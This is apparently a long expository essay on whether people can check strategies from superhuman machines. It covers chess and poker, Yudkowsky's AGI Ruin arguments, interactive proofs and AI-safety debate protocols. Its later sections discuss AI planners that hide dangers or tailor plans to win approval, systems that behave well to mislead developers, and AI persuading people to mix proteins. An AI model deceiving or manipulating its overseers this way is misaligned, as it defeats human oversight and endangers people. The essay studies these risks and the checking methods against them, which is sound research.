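Michie's figure of seven items comes from the psychologist George Miller, who published it in 1956. *The Magical Number Seven* (2015) explains that Miller used the number only rhetorically. Nelson Cowan put the limit at about four items when people cannot rehearse them or combine them into larger groups. Other psychologists doubt that memory has a fixed number of places. They think people spread a limited capacity over everything they are trying to remember, so each added item makes the memory of the others less precise. On any of these accounts, following a branching line of play in one's head quickly becomes difficult.

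But an item can contain a great deal. Someone who speaks a language can remember a word as one item, while someone who doesn't must remember each sound separately. William Chase and Herbert Simon found the same effect in chess in 1973. After looking at a position from a real game for five seconds, a master could put most of the pieces back in place, while a beginner could replace only a few. The master had little or no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Masters see familiar groups of pieces as single items, so four or five items can cover most of the board.

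Knowledge can also reduce calculation. According to Michie, people famous for mental arithmetic are good at quickly finding a plan that makes the arithmetic trivial, but they are not especially fast at the individual steps.

Raw figures for memory and speed therefore understate experts' abilities, but only when the material contains recurring patterns. Berliner and Day knew the usual patterns of the queen ending, but that knowledge was not enough against a defence that kept departing from them.

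### The size of a solved poker game

In 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced an almost perfect strategy for heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Someone who made no mistakes and knew the strategy's every weakness could play 200 hands an hour against it, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and still be unable to reliably distinguish it from an exact solution by their results.

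The game has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, or 1.38 × 10^13 if one merges those that are equivalent, such as hands that differ only by swapping hearts for spades. For each, the strategy specifies how often to fold, call or raise. The strategy and the running totals for improving it would have taken 262 terabytes uncompressed, which the researchers compressed to 10.9 terabytes. The compressed size is nearly 9,000 times what Michie thought a person could store. Printing the strategy for the merged decision points, at 400 to a page, would take about 70 million volumes of 500 pages each.

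Calculating the strategy from scratch is no easier. The method is short enough to describe in an article, but the calculation took 4,800 processor cores 68.5 days. If each processor cycle counts as one of Michie's mental discriminations, a person would need about 100 billion years to finish it. An organised group could conceivably keep the 70 million volumes and look up each decision, but no one could carry out this strategy in their head.

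### A nearly optimal strategy may be far shorter

The main objection to this view is that people rarely need the optimal strategy, and a much shorter one may be almost as good. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a travelling-salesman problem with 1,904,711 cities around the world. By 2007 researchers had found a route at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible, and eliminating the last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount of computation.

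Some strategies for chess endings fit in a person's head. Ivan Bratko, a computer scientist and strong chess player, obtained six rules while working on king and rook against king. They begin with a warning to avoid stalemate and not to leave the rook where the enemy can take it. The player then looks for a mate in two moves. If there isn't one, the player shrinks the area in which the rook confines the enemy king, or failing that brings their own king closer. The last two rules are to make a waiting move and to place the rook between the kings. The rules won't always give the quickest mate, but a formal proof shows that they are sufficient. Michie thought a child could learn them and play this ending as well as a master. Using them takes both memory and calculation, since the player must still look a couple of moves ahead.

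Harder endings need more rules. Alen Shapiro worked with the chess master Danny Kopec on the ending in which a king and a pawn one step from promotion play against a king and rook. Their program produced nine rules based on 35 features of the position. Michie believed that no master could have written them without a computer. Unlike Bratko's rules, they determine only whether White can win, and a player who knows that a position is winning may still not know how to make progress.

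In poker, earlier programs followed solutions to simplified versions of the game. Bowling and colleagues measured how much these programs lost per hand to the nearly perfect strategy, in thousandths of the big blind, the game's basic stake. A program from 2003 lost about 75, one from 2011 lost only 8, and Polaris, which narrowly beat professional players in 2008, lost 22. Professionals commonly hope to win 50 from weaker opponents, so losses of 8 and 22 are small. Parts of the huge, nearly perfect strategy also reduce to simple advice. For instance, the dealer's first action is almost never just to call, so "raise or fold" is very nearly correct.

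Simplified games can still be too large to memorise. By 2012 they had as many as 3.8 × 10^10 decision points. People who played against the nearly perfect strategy online did worse than the old programs. Even the most successful fifth of those who played at least 500 games lost 87 units a hand, though probably few of them were professionals.

How well a shorter strategy does also depends on the opponent. Polaris lost 22 units a hand to the nearly perfect strategy, which is not designed to exploit mistakes. An opponent who knew all of Polaris's weaknesses and exploited them would have won 235 a hand.

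Full chess seems more favourable to the objection. Van Emden and Vellino point out that ordinary computers run programs that play at a rating of 2700, the level of a strong grandmaster. A few people play that well unaided, so a human brain can hold strategies of that strength. But the best programs now play far better, and nobody knows how much of that extra skill a person could learn.

The consequences of a mistake also matter. In the queen ending, an inaccurate move by the attacker often only delays the win, so a learner can ignore many exceptions and still succeed. In other positions, only one move wins. A shorter strategy that omits that move may agree with the table almost everywhere and still fail to win the game.

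## The view that people could not even judge the strategy

Berliner and Day could not win with the queen, but they always knew what a win would look like. On a more pessimistic view, people dealing with the most capable machines would not know even that. They could study a complete plan with unlimited paper and time and still be unable to tell whether to follow it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known case for this view in *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. The piece lists 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, will kill everyone. Several concern judging a machine's plans. Yudkowsky argues that people ask for a plan because they could not make it themselves, so it must rely on something they don't know, even if that is only the fact that these actions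 lead to that result. To foresee the plan's effects in a world they only partly understand, they would have to use their own knowledge, which was not enough to produce the plan. If they could trace every effect in advance, he argues, the planner would have to be much weaker than they are in that field.

The Rubik's Cube shows that this view can't be right for every field. Programs are far better than people at finding short solutions to the cube, yet anyone can trace a solution's effects, because everyone knows what each turn does. People struggle when they don't know the rules that connect a plan's actions to their effects, and Yudkowsky's argument is strongest in those cases.

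### Uncontainable agents

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable in some domain if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and can't do. To a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but containable in the wider world, since the novice knows it won't knock the pieces over. At tic-tac-toe even a perfect player is containable, because people can play perfectly too. Even a fairly stupid program can be uncontainable, because it may surprise people by searching options they find hard to think about.

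An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can use facts that people don't know, so that they might not recognise its solution even when shown it. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a proposal to bring in cold water from the river, but not a drawing of an air conditioner. The machine compresses a vapour, which heats it, releases that heat outdoors, and then lets the vapour expand, which cools it. Someone who doesn't know how pressure affects temperature has no reason to expect cold air, even if the drawing is correct. More paper or faster thinking would not help them much, because they would still not know this fact about the world.

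How often this happens depends on the domain. A domain is "rich" if it has too many irregular possibilities for people to search for all the best strategies, and if its known rules don't let them rule out any outcome for certain. Chess as an abstract game meets only the first condition, but a real chess game meets both, because a player could bribe or drug the opponent, or move a piece while they look away. In Yudkowsky's example, even tic-tac-toe becomes rich if the machine can make its transistors work as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch the other player. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillating circuit did once design a radio, which picked up oscillations from a nearby computer.

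People disagree about how rich the real world is. People in the 11th century could not have guessed what people in the 20th would do, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to know everything important about how the world works. But we now understand some parts of it well enough to set firm limits on what an agent can do. However intelligent an agent is, it should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals.

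The human mind is more likely to follow rules that people don't yet know. MIRI's list includes optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis, and Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to defeat people by means they would not understand even if they saw them. Illusions, hypnosis and psychosis show that brains can respond strangely to what they take in, but they are weaker evidence that a written plan could make its readers approve something they would otherwise refuse.

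### Expecting a win without predicting the moves

People can sometimes have good reason to rely on a strategy they can't follow. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play equally well by making those moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI theory website Arbital, concludes that people who write a superhuman chess program must give up the ability to predict its exact moves unaided. The novelist Vernor Vinge met the same problem when he tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor's rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

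The stronger a chess program is, the more confidently people can predict that it will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities a human opponent would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. The opponent therefore has the same expectations about the next move whichever program is playing. But if the opponent always gave Deep Blue's actual move a probability of one half, RandomBlue would match Deep Blue for 40 moves in only about one game in a trillion, and some of its other choices would probably be blunders. An unexpected move by RandomBlue should therefore make the opponent more hopeful of winning, while one by Deep Blue should make them less hopeful, because Deep Blue has probably found a better move than the one they expected.

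This kind of confidence depends on knowing the program's goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it chose its moves in order to win, so someone who wanted it to win could welcome its strangest moves. If a planner has a goal that people don't share, the same reasoning suggests that it will probably achieve that goal. A strange step in a plan should reassure only people who already have good reason to think the planner's goal matches their own. People can also judge a chess program by the results of thousands of games, but nobody has a comparable record for plans that would reshape the world.

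### People as part of the machinery

Letting a machine plan and leaving the acting to people is little protection if the people cannot judge the plan. Suppose a plan includes a list of DNA sequences to order from a laboratory. If nobody can tell what the resulting proteins will do, it makes little difference whether the machine or a person emails the list. Like the operator of Turing's paper machine, a person who sends it performs the steps without knowing what they will produce. In a scenario from MIRI's list, an AI system bribes or persuades someone who does not know that an AI is involved to mix proteins in a beaker.

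Letting people read a plan first and stop if they don't like it may not protect them, because a planner that could model its readers would avoid writing a plan they would reject. For example, if a plan to produce as many paperclips as possible began with a step for convincing its readers that paperclips are the best thing in the world, they would presumably stop reading. Such a planner would predict this and write something else.

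That answer assumes that the machine chooses plans for their effect on the people who read them. It might instead choose plans only for how well they would work if carried out, and then it would have no reason to disguise anything. Such a machine would be safer, but it is hard to train. If developers reward plans only for sounding effective, they may get effective plans that nobody wants to carry out. If they reward plans that look acceptable, they also reward whatever makes a bad plan look acceptable, including persuasive writing and convenient omissions.

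Separating planning from acting still gives people time to think, ask for a second opinion and refuse. This has some value even for people who cannot judge the plan, because they can refuse everything they don't understand. Yudkowsky objects that such restrictions make the machine safe by making it useless for the task he thinks matters most.

### Honest and deceptive advisers

In the air-conditioner example, nobody is allowed to run the machine or explain how it works. If someone ran it, the 11th-century householder would feel the cold air and know that it worked, without knowing why. A failed test would do very little harm. MIRI's list does not deny that such tests are useful, and Yudkowsky writes that people could make powerful AI safe if they had a century and unlimited retries. He worries about cases where the first serious failure kills everyone, so nobody can learn from it.

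Others expect more warning. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that researchers can already practise overseeing superhuman systems and get better at it. He acknowledged some risk that what works now will fail once systems are powerful enough to take over.

An explanation might also be enough. The householder could learn that compressing air heats it, which anyone can feel by using a bicycle pump and which children now learn at school. Students could never have discovered most of what they learn, so even if people would not have thought of an idea, that is poor evidence that they could not follow it. The air conditioner is an idea that people would not have thought of, but it doesn't show whether there are also ideas that nobody could explain to us, which is what Deutsch and McGinn disagree about.

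Explanations help much less if the adviser is deceptive. Early refrigerants included ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which are poisonous. A dishonest seller could teach the householder everything about pressure and temperature, let them confirm it with a pump, and not mention that a leak could poison them. Everything the seller said would be true, and the householder would have no reason to ask about leaks.

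An honest adviser would mention the poison, but may not know everything either. Engineers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930, and chemists did not realise until the 1970s that they damage the ozone layer. People had made that plan and understood how it worked, but nobody had traced all its effects. If approving a plan required foreseeing all its consequences, people could hardly approve any plan of their own. A more reasonable requirement is to rule out disastrous consequences, which is still difficult but does not require tracing every effect.

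Yudkowsky's argument from ignorance therefore shows that people would depend on the machine's honesty, as patients depend on a surgeon's, but not that the machine would be dishonest. He argues for that separately, chiefly on the grounds that developers don't know how to give a system the goals they intend. He also thinks developers could not establish its honesty by watching its behaviour, since a system that understood its situation could behave well to mislead them. Someone who rejects these arguments can accept everything he writes about the limits of human foresight and still follow the machine's advice.

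### All useful plans, or only world-changing ones

Yudkowsky's claim that no output is both checkable and good enough applies only to what he calls a pivotal act, something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems. He does not recommend this, but uses it to indicate how powerful the act must be. He thinks any act this powerful would have to rely on things people don't know, since otherwise they could do it now. His claim does not rule out many other useful plans that people can judge.

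The LessWrong writer lc, in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, nevertheless considers Yudkowsky's general statement about understandable plans "straightforwardly wrong". lc gives the example of computer security, where AI models were already much better than lc. They could read a program's entire source code and test dozens of unusual cases in less time than lc took to drink a cup of coffee. But lc would have understood almost everything they did if they had described it along the way. This is good evidence that a machine can outperform people by doing more of what people already understand. However, it concerns the models of April 2026 and assumes that models describe their work accurately.

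A commenter on lc's post defended Yudkowsky with a weaker but more plausible claim. People might be able to understand a design for tiny machines that destroy GPUs, but it could take them months or years. They would have to make sure that the machines attacked only GPUs, and not people or the AI system's off switch, and they might have to decide before they had finished. On this view, the problem is partly one of time and organisation.

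Researchers who work on AI safety are divided. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects the views of eight members of the DeepMind team that worked on giving AI systems the right goals. They largely agreed that a powerful AI would consider options people could not foresee, and that human weaknesses make such a system hard to contain. The claim that no checkable output could save the world was among the most controversial. One member objected that checking is easier than producing, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also argued in his reply to Yudkowsky. Another rejected the idea that safety requires a pivotal act. A third thought people may be able to evaluate the reasoning behind a plan even when they can't evaluate its consequences directly. The sample is small, and the members noted that they often accepted a statement while doubting that it made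 disaster much more likely.

If no single drastic act is necessary, people could use only the plans they can check. Some of the DeepMind researchers suggested using AI to explain the risks, improve regulation and help people cooperate. Yudkowsky answers that a less cautious developer would soon build something more dangerous. If so, the consequences of refusing plans that people cannot check depend on whether competitors refuse them too, which is a political question as much as one about human understanding.

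### Limits on anyone's foresight

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaotic systems limit what any intelligence, human or machine, can predict, because small uncertainties in them grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on the local climate.

Pinball is a simpler case. According to AI Impacts, the organisation behind this research, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the disks on the table. After twelve bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, so an initial uncertainty the width of an atom becomes a couple of centimetres, roughly the size of a disk. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more accurately would extend a prediction by only about four bounces.

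Heninger and Johnson think something similar may apply to people. Individual neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how much this affects the brain as a whole. If this chaos makes important parts of human behaviour unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over anyone. One commenter observed that if the superintelligence had to keep correcting its influence, a nature retreat might be enough to free a person from it.

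Other commenters replied that acting successfully doesn't require predicting everything. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, and people build roofs to cope with weather they cannot forecast. A capable planner would avoid plans that depend on unpredictable events. Manipulation doesn't seem to require much foresight either, since ordinary people often manage it.

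A planner also needs only to predict better than its opponents, not perfectly. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, misjudges. In one, it recommended a line of play and detected only when going through the moves that the line led to a draw. It can still easily beat any human player. Chaos reduces a machine's advantage only where nobody can predict much.

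Chaos can help people judge a plan they don't fully understand. If the plan requires a long series of exact events in a chaotic system, with no chance to correct errors, people can reject it because no planner could know that it would work. A plan that allows for corrections is more credible, and it gives people intermediate results to examine before they continue, though this protects them only if the dangerous step doesn't come first.

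## The view that checking is enough

Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that in almost every field of research, checking work is much easier than producing it. He argued that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Confirming that general relativity fits the evidence is far easier than inventing it, and someone who can test a new chip can tell whether it is good without knowing how to build it. Christiano therefore thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong, and too confident, in claiming that people could not check a plan powerful enough to matter. If Christiano is right, people can let machines find strategies, and perhaps carry them out, as long as people can check the strategies.

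Jan Leike, another AI safety researcher, relies on the same principle in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If a language model writes an entire code base, people will miss many of the bugs. But if a second model points out a possible bug, checking whether it is real takes much less effort than finding it. People then have to judge only the problems the second model reports, though they depend on it to find them.

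### Factors as a certificate

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1 among the numbers he believed to be prime. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that it is not, but his method did not reveal its factors. The American mathematician Frank Cole found them in 1903:

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

According to a well-known story, Cole presented this result by working out both sides on a blackboard in silence, and later said that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". The search is long even with some number theory. Any factor of 2^67 − 1 must be one more than a multiple of 134 and must leave a remainder of 1 or 7 when divided by 8. About 720,000 numbers up to the smaller factor meet both conditions. Trying them all at one division a minute, eight hours a day, would take about four years, so Cole needed further shortcuts. Checking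 his answer takes about a hundred single-digit multiplications and some addition, which a careful schoolchild could finish in an hour.

The factors are a certificate, extra information that makes a claim quick to check. Computer scientists call a computation quick if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

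*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares these classes to two kinds of task that people might give an AI system. People can do some tasks themselves, so they can train the system by showing it what to do. With other tasks, they can only judge how well the system has done. For example, few people could make an oddly shaped robot do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it has done one.

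The class NP supports Christiano less than it may seem to, because it contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. For other problems, checking can be harder than finding a solution. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it stops. Christiano answers that the person checking doesn't have to accept every program. If they can't tell whether a program stops, they can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. That works well when the machine can find a clear solution that is about as good, but not when all the strong strategies are hard to understand.

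### One line of play or every reply

A person can check a solution to a Rubik's Cube by making the moves, but a strategy against an opponent has to work against every reply. Suppose a chess program reports that White can force checkmate in five moves. If Black has about 30 legal replies each time, a person checking the claim has to follow 30^4, or about 810,000, lines of play to the end. At ten seconds a line, the check would take more than nine months of eight-hour days.

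The cube claim has the form "there is a sequence x that works". The chess claim has the form "there is a first move x such that, for every reply y, there is a next move z", and so on. Each added "for every" or "there is" can make a claim harder to check, and complexity theorists group problems into levels by how often the two alternate. NP is the first level, with a single "there is". Letting the number of alternations grow with the size of the problem gives PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go belongs to PSPACE if the rules limit the number of turns.

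A single reply that beats a strategy is enough to show that the strategy fails. But in general, nobody knows a short proof that no such reply exists. Nim has one, since a few lines of algebra prove that making every column even wins against all replies. Perfect chess may not have a short proof. Without one, a checker can either go through the replies or find some way to question whoever claims that the strategy works.

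### Questioning an untrusted prover

Questioning can establish things that no written certificate would show the checker. Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, gives an example from a textbook by Sanjeev Arora and Boaz Barak. Someone who cannot distinguish red from green has two wallets that look identical to her. A man who may be lying tells her that one is red and the other green. She can test him as follows:

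1. She holds one wallet in each hand, and he says which is red.
2. She puts her hands behind her back and tosses a coin where he can't see it. If it lands heads, she swaps the wallets.
3. She shows him the wallets again and asks which hand holds the red one.
4. She repeats the last two steps as often as she likes, and rejects his claim if he is ever wrong about whether she swapped them.

If the wallets differ in colour, he always answers correctly. If they are the same, he can only guess, with a one-half chance of being right each time, so he gets through k rounds with probability 2^−k. For 20 rounds, that is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she is almost certain that the wallets differ, though she still can't see the difference.

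In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a stronger, untrusted prover and catches false claims with high probability. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which such a proof exists when the checker can toss coins but has only a reasonable amount of time. A weak checker can therefore confirm the answer to any problem in PSPACE, however powerful the prover is and even if it tries to deceive.

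The central idea is that a prover who lies about a hard problem must keep lying about easier ones, until one is easy enough for the checker to solve alone. An example of a hard problem is counting how many settings of 100 on-off switches satisfy a logical formula. There are 2^100 settings, far too many to try.

The checker writes 1 for "on" and 0 for "off" and turns the formula into a polynomial. The polynomial equals 1 for each setting that satisfies the formula and 0 for every other setting, so its sum over all the settings is the count. The prover states the count and gives a second polynomial, in the first switch alone, that is supposed to be the sum of the original polynomial over all settings of the other 99 switches. The checker confirms that the second polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the stated count. She then replaces the first switch with a random number and asks the prover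 to justify the second polynomial's value there, which is a problem with only 99 switches.

If the count is false, the prover's polynomial must be false too, because the true polynomial's values would not add up to that count. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so at a random number the prover's value is almost certainly false as well. The prover must then defend that value in the next round, and after 100 rounds the checker can calculate the last value herself. If the polynomials have degree at most 300 and she chooses among 10^12 numbers (doing all the arithmetic modulo a prime of that size), she accepts a false count with a probability of at most 3 in 100 million.

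In principle, a person with paper and dice could use a protocol like this to confirm that a position in a game of limited length is a forced win, without searching through the replies. But the theorem limits only the checker's work. The prover still has to do the calculations, which for perfect chess may be beyond any computer. The checker also needs the rules as an exact formula. That is possible for chess, but nobody can write a formula for whether a plan to cure cancer is good.

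### Two machines and a human judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to check claims that only a person can judge. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. One wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" in such a game.

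In one example of a debate, a judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the debate had stopped earlier, the judge might have been wrong. If neither debater has a better reply, the judge can decide without hearing every argument about both places, because each debater has chosen the arguments that seemed strongest.

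Go works in a similar way. A novice cannot evaluate a move by AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play better than any human. But a second copy of the program can answer with its best countermove, the first can reply, and so on until the game ends. The novice then only has to count the score. One game between strong players is evidence about the whole tree of possible games, though not proof, because the loser may have missed a better move.

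Debate can also settle exact questions. Suppose Alice says there are 82,026 primes below 2^20 (about a million), when there are 82,025. Bob asks her for the number in each half of the range. The true numbers are 43,390 and 38,635, so if hers add up to 82,026, at least one must be false. Bob picks a false one, Alice splits that range in half, and they continue. After 20 halvings they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition at each step and do one short test of whether that last number is prime.

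Irving and colleagues proved that, if both sides play perfectly, debate lets a judge with limited time answer any question in PSPACE, as interactive proofs do. Debate doesn't need the polynomials that those proofs use, because the opposing debater finds the lie. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of places in the debate the judge must look at grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a fixed number of places.

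For a system that acts step by step, Irving and colleagues suggest a separate debate about each action during training. These debates would check a strategy's choices in the situations that come up, but would not show that it works in every situation. They call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy, and it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

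The assumption mattered in practice. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false, but could only say that each step had a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

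They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that was published as a factoring challenge. An honest debater says that the number has prime factors smaller than itself, and cites a primality test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that there is no such factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who always knew which one could factor the number. Lucas could likewise prove that 2^67 − 1 had factors, but could not have said which part of the range to search.

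Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes and therefore expect errors about factors to be hard to find. The physics arguments contained no such clue. To construct an argument of that kind, a dishonest debater chooses a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and is about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong. After doing this many times, the debater has many false but plausible claims to build on. An honest argument can be just as long and depend just as much on every step.

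Random checks don't solve the problem, because if one step in a thousand is false, checking ten at random finds it only one time in a hundred. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, when debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only arguments that are small enough to check or that fail only if many steps are wrong. If the debaters can solve only problems in P, debate can settle only problems in MA, rather than all of PSPACE. MA is roughly NP with a checker who can toss coins. This is one of the most serious objections to debate, and Christiano also co-authored the original proposal.

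### Sturdy and delicate arguments

Theorists have since tried to design debates that an honest debater can win without superhuman insight into the opponent's argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debater with the correct answer can win with limited computation. But the debaters must write out the whole argument at a level that people can judge, so they can no longer go straight to the disputed part.

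*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restores that advantage by changing Bob's task. Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to say which is false. Alice then picks an estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, Bob can give low probabilities and Alice cannot show that any of them is unreasonable, so she loses.

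Alice can win with a true claim only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. If she has only a delicate argument, the judge will reject a correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a loss of usefulness, not safety, because an honest Bob still wins on average against false claims. Three new co-authors found an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem and fixed it in a version dated July 2026.

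*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that handles the same class of problems but guarantees that honesty is each debater's best choice on every question, not just on average. In its example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do, and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be unsound or say something else. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of catching her. If she says that only 50 do, one bad paper is enough to reverse the result, and he may have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that an argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

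Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is about 4 for the 66 papers and 50 for the 50 papers. In a debate of d rounds, each splitting a claim into smaller ones, Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least ρ^−d. For five rounds with ρ = 4, that is at least 1 in 1,024, so Bob would catch a liar 95 percent of the time with about 3,000 repetitions. Checking every final claim would take about 9.5 billion checks (99^5). Bob doesn't need to know where the lie is, because he can choose claims at random with the right probabilities.

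They also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it uses the human judge only to answer questions. Shamir's theorem avoids this limit because the checker can turn the problem into a polynomial. Li and colleagues think people probably cannot turn human judgement into a polynomial, because people would have to "read the code" that produces it.

This limit is a problem for strategies that must never fail. The claim that a move wins against all 30 replies is as delicate as an argument can be, because a single good reply refutes it. Its ρ is 30, so choosing replies at random is no better than checking them all. Debate helps with such a claim only if Bob is good enough to find the refutation, as a strong chess program usually is. Claims about average results are less delicate. For example, a poker strategy's average winnings over many thousands of hands hardly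 depend on any one hand.

### Buyers who are not experts

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), makes a different objection, which would hold even if the AI were honest. He compares people who delegate work to AI to the client in a comic video who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client doesn't know what is possible, what to ask for or whether the expert is any good. Wentworth thinks people would be in the same position if they asked AI systems to work out how to give AI the goals people intend.

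Clients like this may also not notice when they have failed, in which case they cannot improve by trial and error. Wentworth sees the same problem in ordinary shopping. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would probably find it worse than it should be in some way he had never thought to check. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice.

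Critics reply that this argument would also imply that people cannot successfully delegate expert work, which they do all the time. Nobody could design every part of a modern aeroplane or telephone, but both work. President Kennedy would not have needed to understand rocketry to see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon, and doctors who could not have invented a vaccine can run a trial to see whether it prevents disease. Others add that a faulty refrigerator is evidence against Christiano's view only if Wentworth could build a better one more easily than he could find its faults, because Christiano claims that checking is easier than making, not that checking is always easy.

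Wentworth answers that clients usually succeed because they could have done the work themselves, or because they are buying something standardised. He notes that patients are easily fooled by placebos, but other doctors have some idea of what should work. His uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write a customer-tracking app. The uncle could tell that the app was slow and full of bugs, but he could not tell in advance which programmers were competent.

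Christiano's case is still good after that exchange, but it often depends on organised groups. Passengers trust aeroplanes partly because regulators, rival engineers and accident investigators check them. A buyer acting alone has much less protection. It is harder to say whether a comparable group could check work beyond all human experts, because nobody in the group would have the relevant expertise. One reviewer of Wentworth's essay thought people could still learn a good deal from AI advisers if they spent a long time on each proposal and had strong protection against deception, which nobody yet knows how to provide.

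Most of the familiar examples involve people who are trying to do good work, so they don't show how well checking works against deception. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a flaw. Kempe made an honest mistake, but someone trying to deceive reviewers could have looked for the flaw they were least likely to notice. Once Heawood had pointed out the mistake, other mathematicians could confirm it. Leike relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find, which helps only if someone, human or machine, finds the flaw in time.

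### Saying exactly what is wanted

Cole's multiplication is convincing because everyone agrees on what it means for two numbers to be the factors of a third. Carlson accepts that an interactive proof of an AI system's safety would first need a property to prove and an exact way to represent it. There is no agreed formal definition of "safe", and even a perfect proof of the wrong property would not show that the system is safe.

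Wentworth's example is choosing the refrigerator that is best by his own long-term values. He could not write down a test for this, and if an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that one model was best, he could not tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about his values. A commenter objected that this is not a hard problem in the sense of complexity theory, because it isn't yet a computational problem. That seems right, but it supports Wentworth's point, because a certificate can only prove a claim that has been stated exactly.

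Software has the same difficulty in a milder form. The buyer of a large piece of code can, in principle, prove that it meets a specification. According to Wentworth, writing the specification is often at least as much work as writing the code, and a security expert would still distrust the assumptions behind it. Partial specifications are easier. A buyer who can't define a good program may still be able to require that it never send customers' data to a stranger. Such requirements can rule out many disasters without settling which plan is best, but only disasters that someone has thought of and described. Debate uses a human judge instead of a formal specification, so its results can be no better than the judge's answers to the simplest questions.

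### Safe, trusted and general

Some claims cannot be checked even when the specifications are exact. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no AI system can be safe, trusted and general at once, as the paper defines these terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is general if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

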